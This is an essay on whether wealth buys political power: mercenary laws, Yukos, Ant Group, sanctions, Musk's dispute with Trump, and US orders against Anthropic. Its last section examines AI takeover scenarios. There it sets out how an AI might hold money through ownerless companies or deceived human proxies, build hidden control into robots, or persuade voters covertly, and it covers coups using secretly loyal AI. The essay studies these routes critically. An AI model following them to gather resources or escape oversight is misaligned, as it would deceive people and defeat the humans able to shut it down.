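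The Montreux Document of 2008, which Switzerland and the Red Cross developed, has more support. It sets out states' existing legal duties when they hire, host or license private military companies, and lists good practices such as vetting staff. It creates no new obligations and has no court. Companies can also seek certification under industry standards, but McFate reports that some executives found the process burdensome and of little benefit, because certified firms did not seem to win more contracts.

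National laws have more force. South Africa passed a law in 1998 requiring its citizens to get permission before giving military help abroad, largely in response to Executive Outcomes, which closed that year. In 2005 Mark Thatcher, son of the former British prime minister, pleaded guilty under this law to helping finance a helicopter for the Equatorial Guinea plot, and paid a fine of 3 million rand. McFate argues that nobody can regulate the market for force, because mercenaries can kill the police. The Equatorial Guinea plotters had no chance to do so, because police arrested them at an airport while they were unarmed.

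Some countries also ban private armies at home, with uneven results. The 1987 Philippine constitution requires the state to dismantle them. In 2009, gunmen of the Ampatuan clan, which dominated Maguindanao province, murdered 58 people to stop a rival from running for governor. The government had tolerated the clan as an ally, and many of the clan's men were official auxiliaries or police with government weapons. Russian law also bans mercenaries, but Wagner operated for years because the government wanted it to.

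In the United States, the Neutrality Act of 1794 makes it a crime to launch or pay for a military expedition from American soil against a country at peace with the United States. Juries did not always enforce it. In 1854, a San Francisco jury took eight minutes to acquit William Walker, who had invaded part of Mexico. Americans also need a government licence to sell military training or weapons abroad, and violations of this rule are easier to prove. In 2024, federal prosecutors charged Goudreau with smuggling weapons to Colombia, an offence they could prove without showing what he planned to do in Venezuela.

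Cherno Njie, a Texas businessman, financed the 2014 attack on Gambia's presidential residence. The presidential guards killed three of the attackers. Njie later pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the Neutrality Act, which carries a maximum prison term of three years, and received a sentence of a year and a day.

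## Can a government strip a rich opponent of money and influence?

A government can often take a rich opponent's money before he hires soldiers, because most of a fortune consists of claims that courts, registries and banks honour, and a government can order them to stop. Russia destroyed its richest man's company in about three years, and China pushed the founder of a giant firm into giving up control of it without jailing him. American officials have found this harder, because judges can overrule them and they sometimes need what the opponent sells.

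### What a fortune is made of

The legal scholar Katharina Pistor argues in *The Secret Code of Capital and the Origin of Wealth Inequality* that lawyers turn ordinary assets into capital by attaching legal rights to them, and that these rights depend on a state's power to coerce. A billionaire's shares are entries in a register, his bank balance is a debt the bank owes him, and he keeps his land because the police would remove a squatter. A patent is the clearest case, since it is only a right to have courts stop other people from using an idea.

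A government can therefore take a fortune without physically seizing it. It can order a bank to refuse payments, a registry to record a new owner, or a court to enforce an enormous tax bill. Gold and cryptocurrency are partial exceptions, because people can hold them without a bank. But anyone spending billions in cryptocurrency will probably need an exchange that obeys some government, and a government can also imprison the owner.

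### How the rich gave up their arms

In *Oligarchy* (2011), the political scientist Jeffrey Winters defined oligarchy as the politics of wealth defence, meaning what very rich people do to protect their fortunes. According to *Billionaires Oligarchy within*, a review of the book in La Vie des idées, he distinguished four types by whether the rich use violence themselves and whether they live under shared institutions or personal rule.

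| Type | Who protects wealth by force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warring | Each rich person separately | Medieval Europe |
| Ruling | Rich people governing together | The Roman Republic |
| Sultanistic | A single ruler | Indonesia under Suharto |
| Civil | A state that follows impersonal laws | The United States |

Winters wrote in *Oligarchy and Democracy* (The American Interest, 2011) that for most of history, rich people had to pay for castles and militias, and a larger fortune required more of them. The modern state then offered to protect property by law, and the rich disarmed in exchange. Their property became safer from robbers and rivals, but the state could now tax their income. They turned to lawyers, accountants and lobbyists, whom Winters calls the income defence industry.

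His best example of a government backing down is the early American income tax. The top rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918, and at first only the richest 1% paid the tax. By 1921, tax filings by the rich had fallen to an average of 19% of their 1916 level. A congressman complained that the government had collected as much at a 10% rate in 1916 as at 65% in 1921, which implies that rich people's reported income had fallen by about 85%. Congress cut taxes on the rich in 1921, 1924 and 1926, and they began filing again.

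The number of tax returns reporting more than $1 million fell from 206 in 1916 to 21 in 1921. Winters calls this a tax strike, which is probably too strong, because 1921 was a year of severe recession and rich people could legally avoid the tax by buying tax-free municipal bonds. Still, the government could have closed that loophole or hired more inspectors, but it chose to lower the rates.

La Vie des idées criticises Winters for often assuming that rich rulers sought power to protect their wealth, when they may have sought wealth to protect their power. The review also questions whether any unequal society would fall outside his definition of oligarchy. However, his account of how the rich came to depend on the state doesn't need that label, and the Russian case supports his account.

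### Khodorkovsky and Yukos

In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky was Russia's richest man, with a fortune that Forbes put at more than $15 billion, according to *Who Is Mikhail Khodorkovsky?* His company, Yukos, was the country's largest oil producer. He funded opposition parties and had confronted President Vladimir Putin on television about corruption. Police arrested him on 25 October that year.

The government then used ordinary legal tools, one after another, and never had to announce that it was confiscating the company. The tax authorities demanded $7.4 billion in back taxes, a bill that interest and penalties eventually raised to $28 billion, according to World Finance's *The Yukos saga*. To collect it, the state seized Yuganskneftegaz, which produced most of Yukos's oil, and auctioned it in December 2004 for about $9.4 billion to an unknown company, which the state-controlled oil firm Rosneft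 bought within days. A court sentenced Khodorkovsky to nine years in prison in 2005, and Yukos went bankrupt in 2006.

The Irish Times' *$50bn award levied against Russia* reports that in 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague called the seizure of Yuganskneftegaz "a devious and calculated expropriation". The tribunal awarded about $50 billion to shareholders who had held 70.5% of Yukos. It would have awarded a third more if it had not found that Yukos contributed to its own losses by abusing tax breaks.

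The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's final appeal on 17 October 2025, by which time Russia owed the Yukos shareholders over $65 billion with interest, according to OSW's *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'* (2025). The shareholders were still trying to collect in October 2026, when an English court required Russia to put up nearly £1 million as security while it appealed against enforcement there, citing a "real risk" that Russia would not pay if it lost (Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*). Foreign courts could not return the shareholders' oil company inside Russia, despite giving them a very valuable claim.

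Khodorkovsky left Russia after Putin pardoned him in December 2013. The Washington Times (2021) reported that no powerful Russian businessman had challenged Putin politically since Khodorkovsky's arrest. Yevgeny Prigozhin challenged him in 2023, but with soldiers the state had paid for. Another businessman, Oleg Tinkov, criticised the invasion of Ukraine in April 2022. He said that officials threatened to nationalise the bank he had founded, and that he had to sell his 35% stake for about 3% of its real value. By then the government hardly needed to prosecute anyone, because rich Russians knew what had happened to Yukos.

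### Jack Ma and Ant Group

Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, also controlled Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay. In October 2020 Ant was about to sell shares for at least $34 billion in what would have been the largest listing in history, valuing the company at more than $300 billion. In a speech in Shanghai on 24 October, Ma accused Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops and regulators of stifling innovation. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai stock exchange halted the listing the next day, two days before trading was due to start.

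Ma then stayed out of public view until January 2021. That April, regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market position. In January 2023, Ant announced that Ma's share of its voting rights would fall from over 50% to about 6%. That July, Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, roughly three-quarters less than before the speech. By then, Ma's estimated fortune had fallen from about $61 billion to about $30 billion.

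The regulators had reasons other than the speech. Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but kept only about 2% on its own books, so banks would have suffered most of the losses if borrowers had defaulted. But regulators knew this when they approved the listing, and the timing makes it hard to believe the speech was irrelevant.

China treated Ma much more mildly than Russia treated Khodorkovsky. Ma kept his freedom and tens of billions of dollars, and in February 2025 he sat in the front row when President Xi Jinping met business leaders to encourage private investment. The Chinese government seems to have cared more about control of Ant than about personal wealth. It also had an economic reason to be lenient, because frightened entrepreneurs invest less.

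### Freezing Russian businessmen's assets

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze the assets of hundreds of Russian businessmen and officials. A frozen asset still legally belongs to its owner, but he cannot sell or use it. By March 2023, a joint task force of the United States and its allies said it had frozen more than $58 billion belonging to sanctioned Russians. That total excludes the roughly $300 billion in Russian central bank reserves that the allies also froze.

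The economists Filip Novokmet, Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman estimated that rich Russians held around $800 billion abroad in 2015. The $58 billion that governments froze is only about 7% of that, but they did not try to freeze most of the rest, because many of its owners were never sanctioned. Even the men who were sanctioned often held property through trusts, relatives and shell companies, and some moved their yachts to Turkey or the United Arab Emirates, neither of which joined the sanctions.

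Governments found it much harder to confiscate assets than to freeze them. Roman Abramovich sold Chelsea football club in May 2022 under British supervision, but the £2.5 billion proceeds were still frozen at the end of 2025. In 2023 the United States confiscated $5.4 million from the businessman Konstantin Malofeyev for Ukraine, a tiny fraction of the total frozen. European courts also reviewed the freezes, and in April 2024 the EU's General Court annulled the original sanctions listings of the bankers Mikhail Fridman and Petr Aven, though later listings kept their assets frozen.

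Some supporters of the freezes hoped that the businessmen would press Putin to end the war. Khodorkovsky's case suggests that this had little chance of working, because Putin could take far more from them than any Western government could.

The freezes also show the limits of spreading a fortune across countries. Pistor writes that owners of capital no longer depend on a single state, since most countries enforce rights created under another country's law. But she adds that English and New York law dominate global finance. A Russian who moved money to London to protect it from Putin became dependent on the British government instead.

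### Musk's break with Trump

In June 2025 Elon Musk attacked President Trump's tax and spending bill, months after helping him win the presidency. Trump replied that the easiest way to save "Billions and Billions of Dollars" was to end Musk's subsidies and contracts (NTD's *Musk Begins Decommissioning SpaceX Dragon Amid Fallout With Trump*). SpaceX alone had about $22 billion in federal contracts. Tesla's shares fell by about 14% in a day, cutting the company's value by roughly $150 billion before the government had cancelled any subsidies or contracts.

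Musk answered that SpaceX would start decommissioning Dragon, then the only American spacecraft carrying crews to the International Space Station. A few hours later, a stranger on X advised both men to cool off, and Musk withdrew the threat, according to *Elon Musk says SpaceX could begin 'decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft'* (2025). Carrying it out could have hurt NASA badly, but it would also have broken a contract that Senator Elizabeth Warren valued in a letter at roughly $5 billion.

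The White House ordered the Defense Department and NASA to collect information on SpaceX's contracts (Fox Business, *White House reviewing SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk spat loses steam*). Officials concluded that most of them were too important to cut (Semafor, *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat*, 2025). Legal experts told Bloomberg (2025) that cancelling contracts would also have brought court challenges. The law might have slowed Trump down, but the bigger obstacle was probably that no other company could do the work. SpaceX's advantage may not last. Semafor adds that Musk's unpredictability had led other countries to look for alternatives to his satellites.

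Neither Trump nor Musk ruined the other, but Musk changed his political plans. He announced a new party in July 2025, soon dropped it, and went back to funding Republicans. He spent $474 million in the 2026 cycle, according to a New York Times count cited in Jeyaretnam (2026), *Musk Downplays Support of Republican Candidates After Record Election Spending*. SpaceX won $6.45 billion in public contracts after Trump's threats, according to Cavalli (2026), *Trump-Musk, la pace si firma a rate*.

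Musk's donations can be read as insurance against losing the $22 billion in contracts. If a fifth of that were profit, the $474 million in donations would pay for itself by reducing the risk of losing them all by about 11 percentage points. But SpaceX might have won the new contracts anyway, for the same reason that it kept the old ones, and Musk had supported Republicans before the dispute. Two weeks after the election he said, "I'm not MAGA." It is hard to say whether Trump's threats kept Musk's money on the Republican side.

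### The orders against Anthropic

In a letter on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its two most advanced AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic turned the models off for all customers to be sure of complying, although the letter did not order a general shutdown (CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*).

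Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the legal basis was probably a 2018 export law. The law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. Officials had often used this power to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly. They did not publish the letter, and a senior official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed it and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, after a 19-day interruption.

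The government may have had a sincere security concern. Anthropic said officials were worried about ways to get around its models' safety controls, but it considered these workarounds minor and common to other companies' models. Just Security reports speculation that the government singled Anthropic out because of an earlier dispute with the Pentagon, but speculation is weak evidence of motive. Whatever the motive, a single letter was enough to take Anthropic's best products off the market within a day.

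After Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain under two laws. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin struck down one of those designations as unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with the company.

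On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by 2 to 1. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable because the company's restrictions might cause military operations to fail. Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The courts had only limited the damage. The Pentagon could refuse to buy from Anthropic, but Lin's ruling barred it from using the designation in that case to cut the company off from everyone who sold to the military.

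### When a government will carry out its threat

Suppose that breaking a rich opponent is worth G to a government, that losing what his company supplies would cost it R, and that courts would block the attempt with probability b. The attempt itself costs K in legal fees, bad publicity and frightened investors. The government has a reason to go ahead when

(1 − b)(G − R) > K

With Yukos, b was close to zero. R was also close to zero because the oil wells kept producing under Rosneft. With SpaceX, R was enormous. Anthropic was easier for the Pentagon to replace, since its rival OpenAI agreed to work with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action. Anthropic had to rely mainly on the courts. A factory owner or oil magnate can be very rich and still have little protection from R, because the state can keep his workers and equipment.

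Capital flight, in which owners move money abroad, mainly raises K and reduces what the government can seize. It works best for people who leave early and own shares or cash. Oil fields can't be moved, and money still within a bank's reach can be frozen before its owner reacts. La Vie des idées cites an argument by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that elites accept democracy more readily once their wealth is mobile. This fits the fear expressed by opponents of California's Proposition 40 that rich residents would leave.

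### The law protects fortunes and restrains their owners

The courts that protect an American billionaire from the president would also punish him for raising a private army. *Oligarchy in the U.S.A*, in In These Times, describes Winters's view of this as a bargain. In what he calls a civil oligarchy, the state guarantees property, and even the richest people can be disarmed and have to obey the law. He also counts Singapore as a civil oligarchy, so elections aren't essential to the bargain.

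Under arbitrary rule, courts protect neither a rich person nor the people he might harm. No court stopped Prigozhin's mercenaries while Putin wanted them, and none could protect Prigozhin or his business after the mutiny. Where the state is too weak to protect property, Winters expects the rich to arm themselves again, as Haitian businessmen did when they paid gangs to guard their property.

Arbitrary rulers have limits too. Suharto protected Indonesia's rich for decades, but Balkinization's *Winters on Oligarchy* (2011) recounts that they deserted him when his children's looting threatened their fortunes, and he fell from power. A financial crisis and mass protests also helped bring him down in 1998.

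A rich person who wants to seize a government needs working courts and banks to keep his money while he prepares, but the same institutions can stop him if they discover the plan. If he weakens them first, a ruler or a rival with more soldiers can take his fortune before he has enough force to defend it.

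## Would a rich AI meet the same limits?

The argument that an AI could buy its way to power usually has four steps. First, the AI earns or steals money. Second, it pays people and firms to do things it can't, such as signing a lease or handling equipment. Third, it uses its money and helpers to influence officials and the public. Fourth, it gains control of enough armed force that nobody can shut it down. The first two steps are mostly ordinary commerce. The record of elections, lobbying and mercenaries is relevant to the last two, at which rich people have often failed.

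### How takeover arguments use money

Money plays a small part in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed six abilities that would make an AI strategically powerful. One was economic productivity, because wealth can buy influence, services and computer hardware. The others were improving its own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking and inventing technology. In his main takeover scenario, the AI prepares in secret and then strikes with weapons it has invented. He thought the AI might instead manipulate financial markets or hijack political processes, but he noted that these methods could be needlessly slow because the AI would have to wait for people to act.

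Money plays a larger part in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He assumed that an AI able to do any remote worker's job would take about 10³⁰ computing operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computers that had trained it could then run it for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

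which means about 300 million copies for one year. These copies could earn money as engineers, scientists and traders and spend it on more hardware, until they had a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. They would also need somewhere to run that nobody could switch off. Karnofsky suggested that they could recruit human allies, through promises, threats or deception, who would buy property and rent servers for them. The authorities would see only a human business. He simply assumed that the AIs would want to overthrow humanity and would work together, so the essay describes what such a group could do, without estimating how likely it is to exist.

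Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, listed money among eleven things that could help an AI gain power. He expected the amount of power an AI could get to depend on its starting position, its abilities and the competition it faced. He also stressed that an AI may seek power and fail to get it. For example, a laboratory might notice that its system had tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, and shut the system down.

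Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In their illustrative story, an escaped AI gets money online and spends it on computing power and human help, but it defeats humanity with an engineered virus. They don't claim to know the route a real AI would take. They compare such an AI to a chess program, which will beat an amateur even though nobody can predict its moves.

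None of these accounts relies on money alone, and in all of them the AI can spend its money on things that are already for sale, such as servers or laboratory chemicals. Buying these does not require finding a corrupt official and hoping that he keeps his word. The evidence that governments and armies are hard to buy is therefore a good objection to a plan that requires buying them, but it has very little bearing on a plan to buy computers and invent a weapon, which depends on the AI's technical ability.

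### Can an AI own anything?

AI systems are not legal persons. They can't own property, sue or be a party to a contract, and American courts have refused to recognise one as an inventor or an author. A program can make a binding purchase, but in law the buyer is the person or company using the program. Idaho passed a law against granting AI legal personhood in 2022, and Utah passed one in 2024.

An AI can still attract money. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on X. Fans later sent it cryptocurrencies worth tens of millions of dollars on paper at their peak. But the chatbot's creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet and could decide whether to treat the money as the chatbot's.

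Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued since 2014 that company law offers a way around this. A person sets up a limited liability company and writes an operating agreement that requires it to follow a program's output. The founder transfers the program to the company and then withdraws as its only member. The company remains a legal person that can own property, make contracts and sue, but no human owns or directs it.

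Many American states dissolve such a company if it has no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern replied that in some states the operating agreement can override that rule, and that two such companies could own each other. Another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, answered in 2018 that courts were unlikely to read the statutes this way, since legislators wrote them for businesses with human owners. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki thought the scheme would work and found this alarming. He expected states to be slow to close the loophole because they compete for company registrations.

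Even if Bayern is right, the company would need a bank account, and American banks normally have to identify a human being who controls a company. The AI could pay someone to pose as that person, but he could empty the account. To deter or limit theft, the AI could threaten to expose him or divide the money among many such people, though each of them might reveal the arrangement. The AI could avoid banks by using cryptocurrency, but only when buying from sellers who accept it.

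Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that people will probably own most of the AI systems that do valuable work, so the earnings will go to the owners. An AI that writes advertisements, for example, doesn't need wages. It might slip in a line that serves its own purposes, but it will not build up savings. Grace describes a possible world in which AI systems gain little power despite their abilities, because they own no property, cannot vote, are not paid and are widely distrusted.

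Grace also doubted that intelligence is as useful for gaining power as people assume. By her rough figures, Americans with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. A genius in the Stone Age might spend all day getting a pot of water, while an ordinary person today can order drinks from across the ocean because they have access to what a whole society has produced. An AI's power would similarly depend on what society lets it do. She added that the usual argument that AI would take over also applies to large corporations, which pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do things no individual can, yet people have kept them more or less under control.

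The comparison with corporations is the weakest of these points, because corporations are made up of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or quit. A company staffed by copies of one AI might have no one who would do so. The IQ figures describe people who each have one body and limited working hours, while an AI could run as millions of copies. An AI could partly make up for its lack of legal rights by relying on the human allies Karnofsky describes, or by stealing.

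Grace's argument is strongest for systems only somewhat more capable than people. She accepts that AI systems might take power in the long run as they improve. She also mentions that they could gain power without money, by persuading people that AI systems are an oppressed minority and should have more of it.

### People whom AI makes rich

A person or company that grows rich from AI has none of these legal problems. AI companies and their investors already fund super PACs. If AI only makes some people richer, the evidence about billionaires applies directly to them, though the sums are larger. That evidence is less informative if AI also replaces the people whose cooperation a billionaire has to buy.

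In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how advanced AI could help people seize power. Seizing power has always required help from many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom could refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work. The researchers were most worried about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and they described three dangers. An institution might replace its staff with AI systems that obey only its leader. Someone might secretly train AI systems to serve him while they appear to serve their users, including the military. Or a small group might have exclusive access to the best AI for planning, hacking and designing weapons.

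Money has little to do with any of these. The head of an AI company could misuse its systems because he controls them, while a much richer customer would get only the services the company chose to sell. This route is more worrying in one respect, since it avoids most of the difficulties of converting wealth into power. A limit on campaign donations would not address it, so it calls for different safeguards. Davidson and his colleagues proposed testing AI systems for hidden loyalties, training them to refuse to help with coups, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems.

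*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose power without anyone trying to take it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces workers and soldiers, governments and companies have less reason to serve people, and voting may not be enough to make up for that. The losses could reinforce each other. Companies that no longer depend on workers could lobby for rules that suit them, and a government that taxes AI companies instead of wages would have more reason to listen to those companies.

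Oil states are a partial precedent. Governments that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and tend to be less democratic, though Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. Kulveit and colleagues present no measurements, and people who saw the process coming could vote to tax AI or spread its ownership while they still had influence. But studies of donations and lobbying could not have revealed the problem they describe, because those studies all took place in societies that depended on human labour.

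### Which limits would AI weaken?

The obstacles that rich buyers have met have different causes, and AI would not affect them all equally.

| Obstacle | How AI could weaken it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The people he needs refuse to sell | AI does their work instead | Voters and legislators, whose consent the law requires |
| No court enforces a corrupt bargain | Software pays automatically once the seller delivers | Software can't check a secret ballot |
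| Accomplices talk | Fewer people need to know | Payments and computers leave traces |
| Rivals spend money too | Better persuasion and lobbying | Rivals can use AI as well |
| Soldiers disobey or change sides | Autonomous weapons replace them | Whoever controls the software can change sides |
| The state takes his money | The state comes to depend on what he supplies | The state can seize buildings and computers |

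A donor can already lock cryptocurrency in a smart contract, a program that could pay a legislator automatically if the official record showed that he had voted for a bill. Neither would have to trust the other. But a bribe written in a public program is easy to prosecute, and the program would have to rely on a person to report anything that isn't in a public record, such as whether a regulator had ignored a violation.

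Secrecy may change more, because AI could reduce the number of people who need to know a secret. By the earlier rough estimate, Montesinos's 1,600 accomplices in Peru had about a 20% chance of keeping his secret for a year. If AI had done most of their work and only 50 people had known, the chance would have been about 95%. But the AI systems would also have to keep the secret, and investigators could read their records or question copies of them.

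### Chatbots that argue back

Political advertisements have small effects partly because they can't answer a viewer's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) studied 76,977 British adults who each talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Conversations averaged nine minutes. Models told simply to be persuasive moved people's agreement by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and models told to use facts and evidence moved it by nearly 11. Where the researchers checked again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

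Money bought less of an advantage than one might expect. The researchers took a small, freely available model and trained a second model to pick its most persuasive replies. This raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model. Many small models can run on a laptop, so a billionaire's poorer opponents could afford a persuasive chatbot too.

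People's views of candidates were harder to change than their views on issues, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), chatbots argued for a leading candidate in three national elections. In the 2024 American election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The effects were around 10 points in Canada and Poland. Even the American effects were larger than those of typical video advertisements. However, Nature Asia (2025) noted that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not hold in a real campaign.

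Chatbots can now also out-persuade skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters against the AI did not close the gap. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, so its advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. AI also raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional canvassers whose base pay was £140 an hour.

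Campaigns need people to act as well as agree. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The change in behaviour came mostly from people who already supported the cause. The models that changed the most minds were not the ones that got the most signatures, so a campaign would need different methods to persuade people and to get them to act.

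### Getting voters to talk to a chatbot

All of these experiments paid people to take part, and a campaign would have to find voters willing to talk. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated what this would cost. In their surveys, a conversation with a chatbot and a video by a human advocate were about equally persuasive. Each raised support for one immigration policy by about 13 points at first and 5 points a month later. They then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including computing costs. If one conversation in 20 has a lasting effect, the cost per persuaded voter is

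$3.68 / 0.05 ≈ $74

Offering people a dollar to talk lowered the estimated cost to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website for paid survey work, lowered it to $48. The estimate for ordinary video advertising was $100.

The comparison's assumptions favour the chatbot. Advertisements work less well in real life than in a survey where people have to watch them, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain in real life. They used the lowest answer, 1%, for the advertisements but assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect. With the experts' median answer of 14%, the advertisements would cost only about $7 per persuaded voter. Applying the same 14% to the chatbot would raise its cost to between $340 and $530. These prices are for changing someone's mind about a policy, which is probably easier than changing their vote for president.

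Scale is also a problem. The paid invitation reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages. At that response rate, showing it to 130 million Americans would persuade about 57,000. If those people were spread evenly across the country, only about 5,000 would live in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, where Trump's combined margin in 2024 was about 230,000.

These figures come from 2025, and the chatbots have improved since. Chen, Kalla and Le found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) that newer models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But a more persuasive chatbot still can't persuade people who never start a conversation with it.

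A company that already has millions of users could try to persuade them without having to recruit an audience. To test what such a company could do, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). After four weeks, they secretly told the chatbot to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

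The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, those effects would have changed the result by about 1 point and 21 points, respectively. The hidden arguments had few chances to work. After five weeks, only a third of users had come across one, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. Even then, 40% of users never saw a hidden argument. Users with the persuasive chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

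A small effect could still matter if the audience is large enough. If a company had 50 million voters among its users and moved 1% of them, it would gain 500,000 votes at almost no extra cost. But the 1-point estimate could easily be due to chance. The researchers also chose a subject on which few people have firm views, and they expect a smaller effect in a prominent election. Owning a popular chatbot may be like owning a news channel, where the owner's influence depends on keeping an audience that can leave. Outsiders can also test a chatbot by asking it the same questions every week and comparing the answers.

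### AI lobbyists

There is much less research on AI in lobbying. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,100 American state legislators, some written by students and some by the early language model GPT-3. The response rate for the AI's emails was lower by less than two percentage points. This shows that even a primitive model could pass for a constituent, though a reply is a very weak form of access.

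In 2023 the legal researcher John Nay had a language model read bills in Congress, decide whether each one affected a particular company, and draft a letter asking the sponsor for changes. The model correctly judged whether a bill affected the company about 75% of the time. Always answering "no" would have been right about 71% of the time, so the model added little, but current models are far more capable.

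Cheaper lobbying would help most with the work Hall and Deardorff described, supplying friendly legislators with research and draft text. A rich client can already pay for this, while a small charity often can't, so falling costs might help the charity more. AI could also make narrow favours harder to hide by reading every amendment to a long bill and telling voters who would profit from it. But once every group can send a well-researched letter, legislators may ignore letters and rely more on people they know, and lobbyists who know them are expensive to hire.

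### Weapons that don't need willing soldiers

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners attempting a coup had tanks in Moscow, but the KGB's elite Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a human decision each time, would not refuse such an order. It also would not desert or warn the police, as men in several mercenary plots have done.

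At $500 each, a million explosive drones would cost $500 million, close to what Musk spent on the 2026 elections. Obtaining them would be harder than paying for them. Ukraine's manufacturers made around two million drones in 2024, mostly with Chinese parts, and the Chinese government can restrict exports of those parts. American law bans flying an armed drone without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration. The fine is only $25,000, but federal laws on explosives carry long prison sentences. A factory making weapons by the million is also much harder to hide than a group of 70 mercenaries.

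Holding territory with robots would require machines that can search houses, guard prisoners and repair each other. Such robots would considerably change the cost of holding territory. If robots at $50,000 each could replace the 60,000 police and soldiers that Port-au-Prince would need, they would cost $3 billion, excluding repairs and electricity.

The owner of a robot army could still be betrayed by whoever can update its software. One engineer could take over the whole force at once, whereas a disloyal general has to persuade his troops to follow him. This danger would be smaller if the owner were an AI acting for itself, since it may be able to write and check the software itself. It would still need people to make the robots' parts until machines could do that.

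A rich AI may also not need to buy weapons. Karnofsky suggested that AIs could build hidden means of control into robots that people order for their own use, or take over military equipment that AIs already operate. Davidson and colleagues feared that a person with secretly loyal AI systems could do the same. In both cases a government would have paid for and licensed the weapons, as Russia did for Wagner.

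### An AI's weaker legal position

An AI acting for itself would have less protection from the state than any billionaire. Courts upheld some of Anthropic's rights against the Pentagon, but an AI with no owner has no legal rights. It can't seek asylum abroad or become a political prisoner whose supporters demand its release. The public would probably not object much if a government seized the money of a machine that nobody admitted to owning.

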